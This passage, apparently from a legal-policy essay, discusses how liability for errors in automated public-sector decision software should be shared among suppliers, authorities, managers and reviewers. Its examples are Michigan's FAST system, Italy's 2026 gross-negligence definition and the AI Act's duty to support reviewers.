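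A supplier can prevent some errors more cheaply than the authority can. Suppose a firm could spend €200,000 to correct a flaw that would otherwise cost an authority €2 million in compensation. If the contract caps the firm's liability at €100,000, the firm saves money by leaving the flaw alone. A cap of €500,000 would give it a reason to correct the flaw. Unlimited recourse is not obviously better, because the firm would charge more for the risk and might still go bankrupt when the claim came. An authority that expected to recover everything would also have less reason to run its own tests on the software.

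Recourse should not cover errors that the authority ordered. Michigan asked for decisions made without staff, and it would be odd if the state could make FAST pay simply for providing them. CSG's position is less clear, because it helped the state decide what to ask for.

Within an authority, the manager who sets the workload can usually prevent more errors than the official who reviews the files. Yet Italy's 2026 definition of gross negligence applies more easily to the reviewer. It covers asserting something that the file disproves, as she does if she overlooks a payslip. The manager who gave her 200 files a day made no such assertion, so he is grossly negligent only if he broke a clear rule, such as the AI Act's duty to give reviewers the support they need, once that duty applies. The reviewer could then become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors that her manager was better placed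 to prevent.

The ruling on Geskey suggests a partial solution. If officials know that a written warning will protect them, they have a reason to give one, and a director who receives it and does nothing can no longer say that she did not know.
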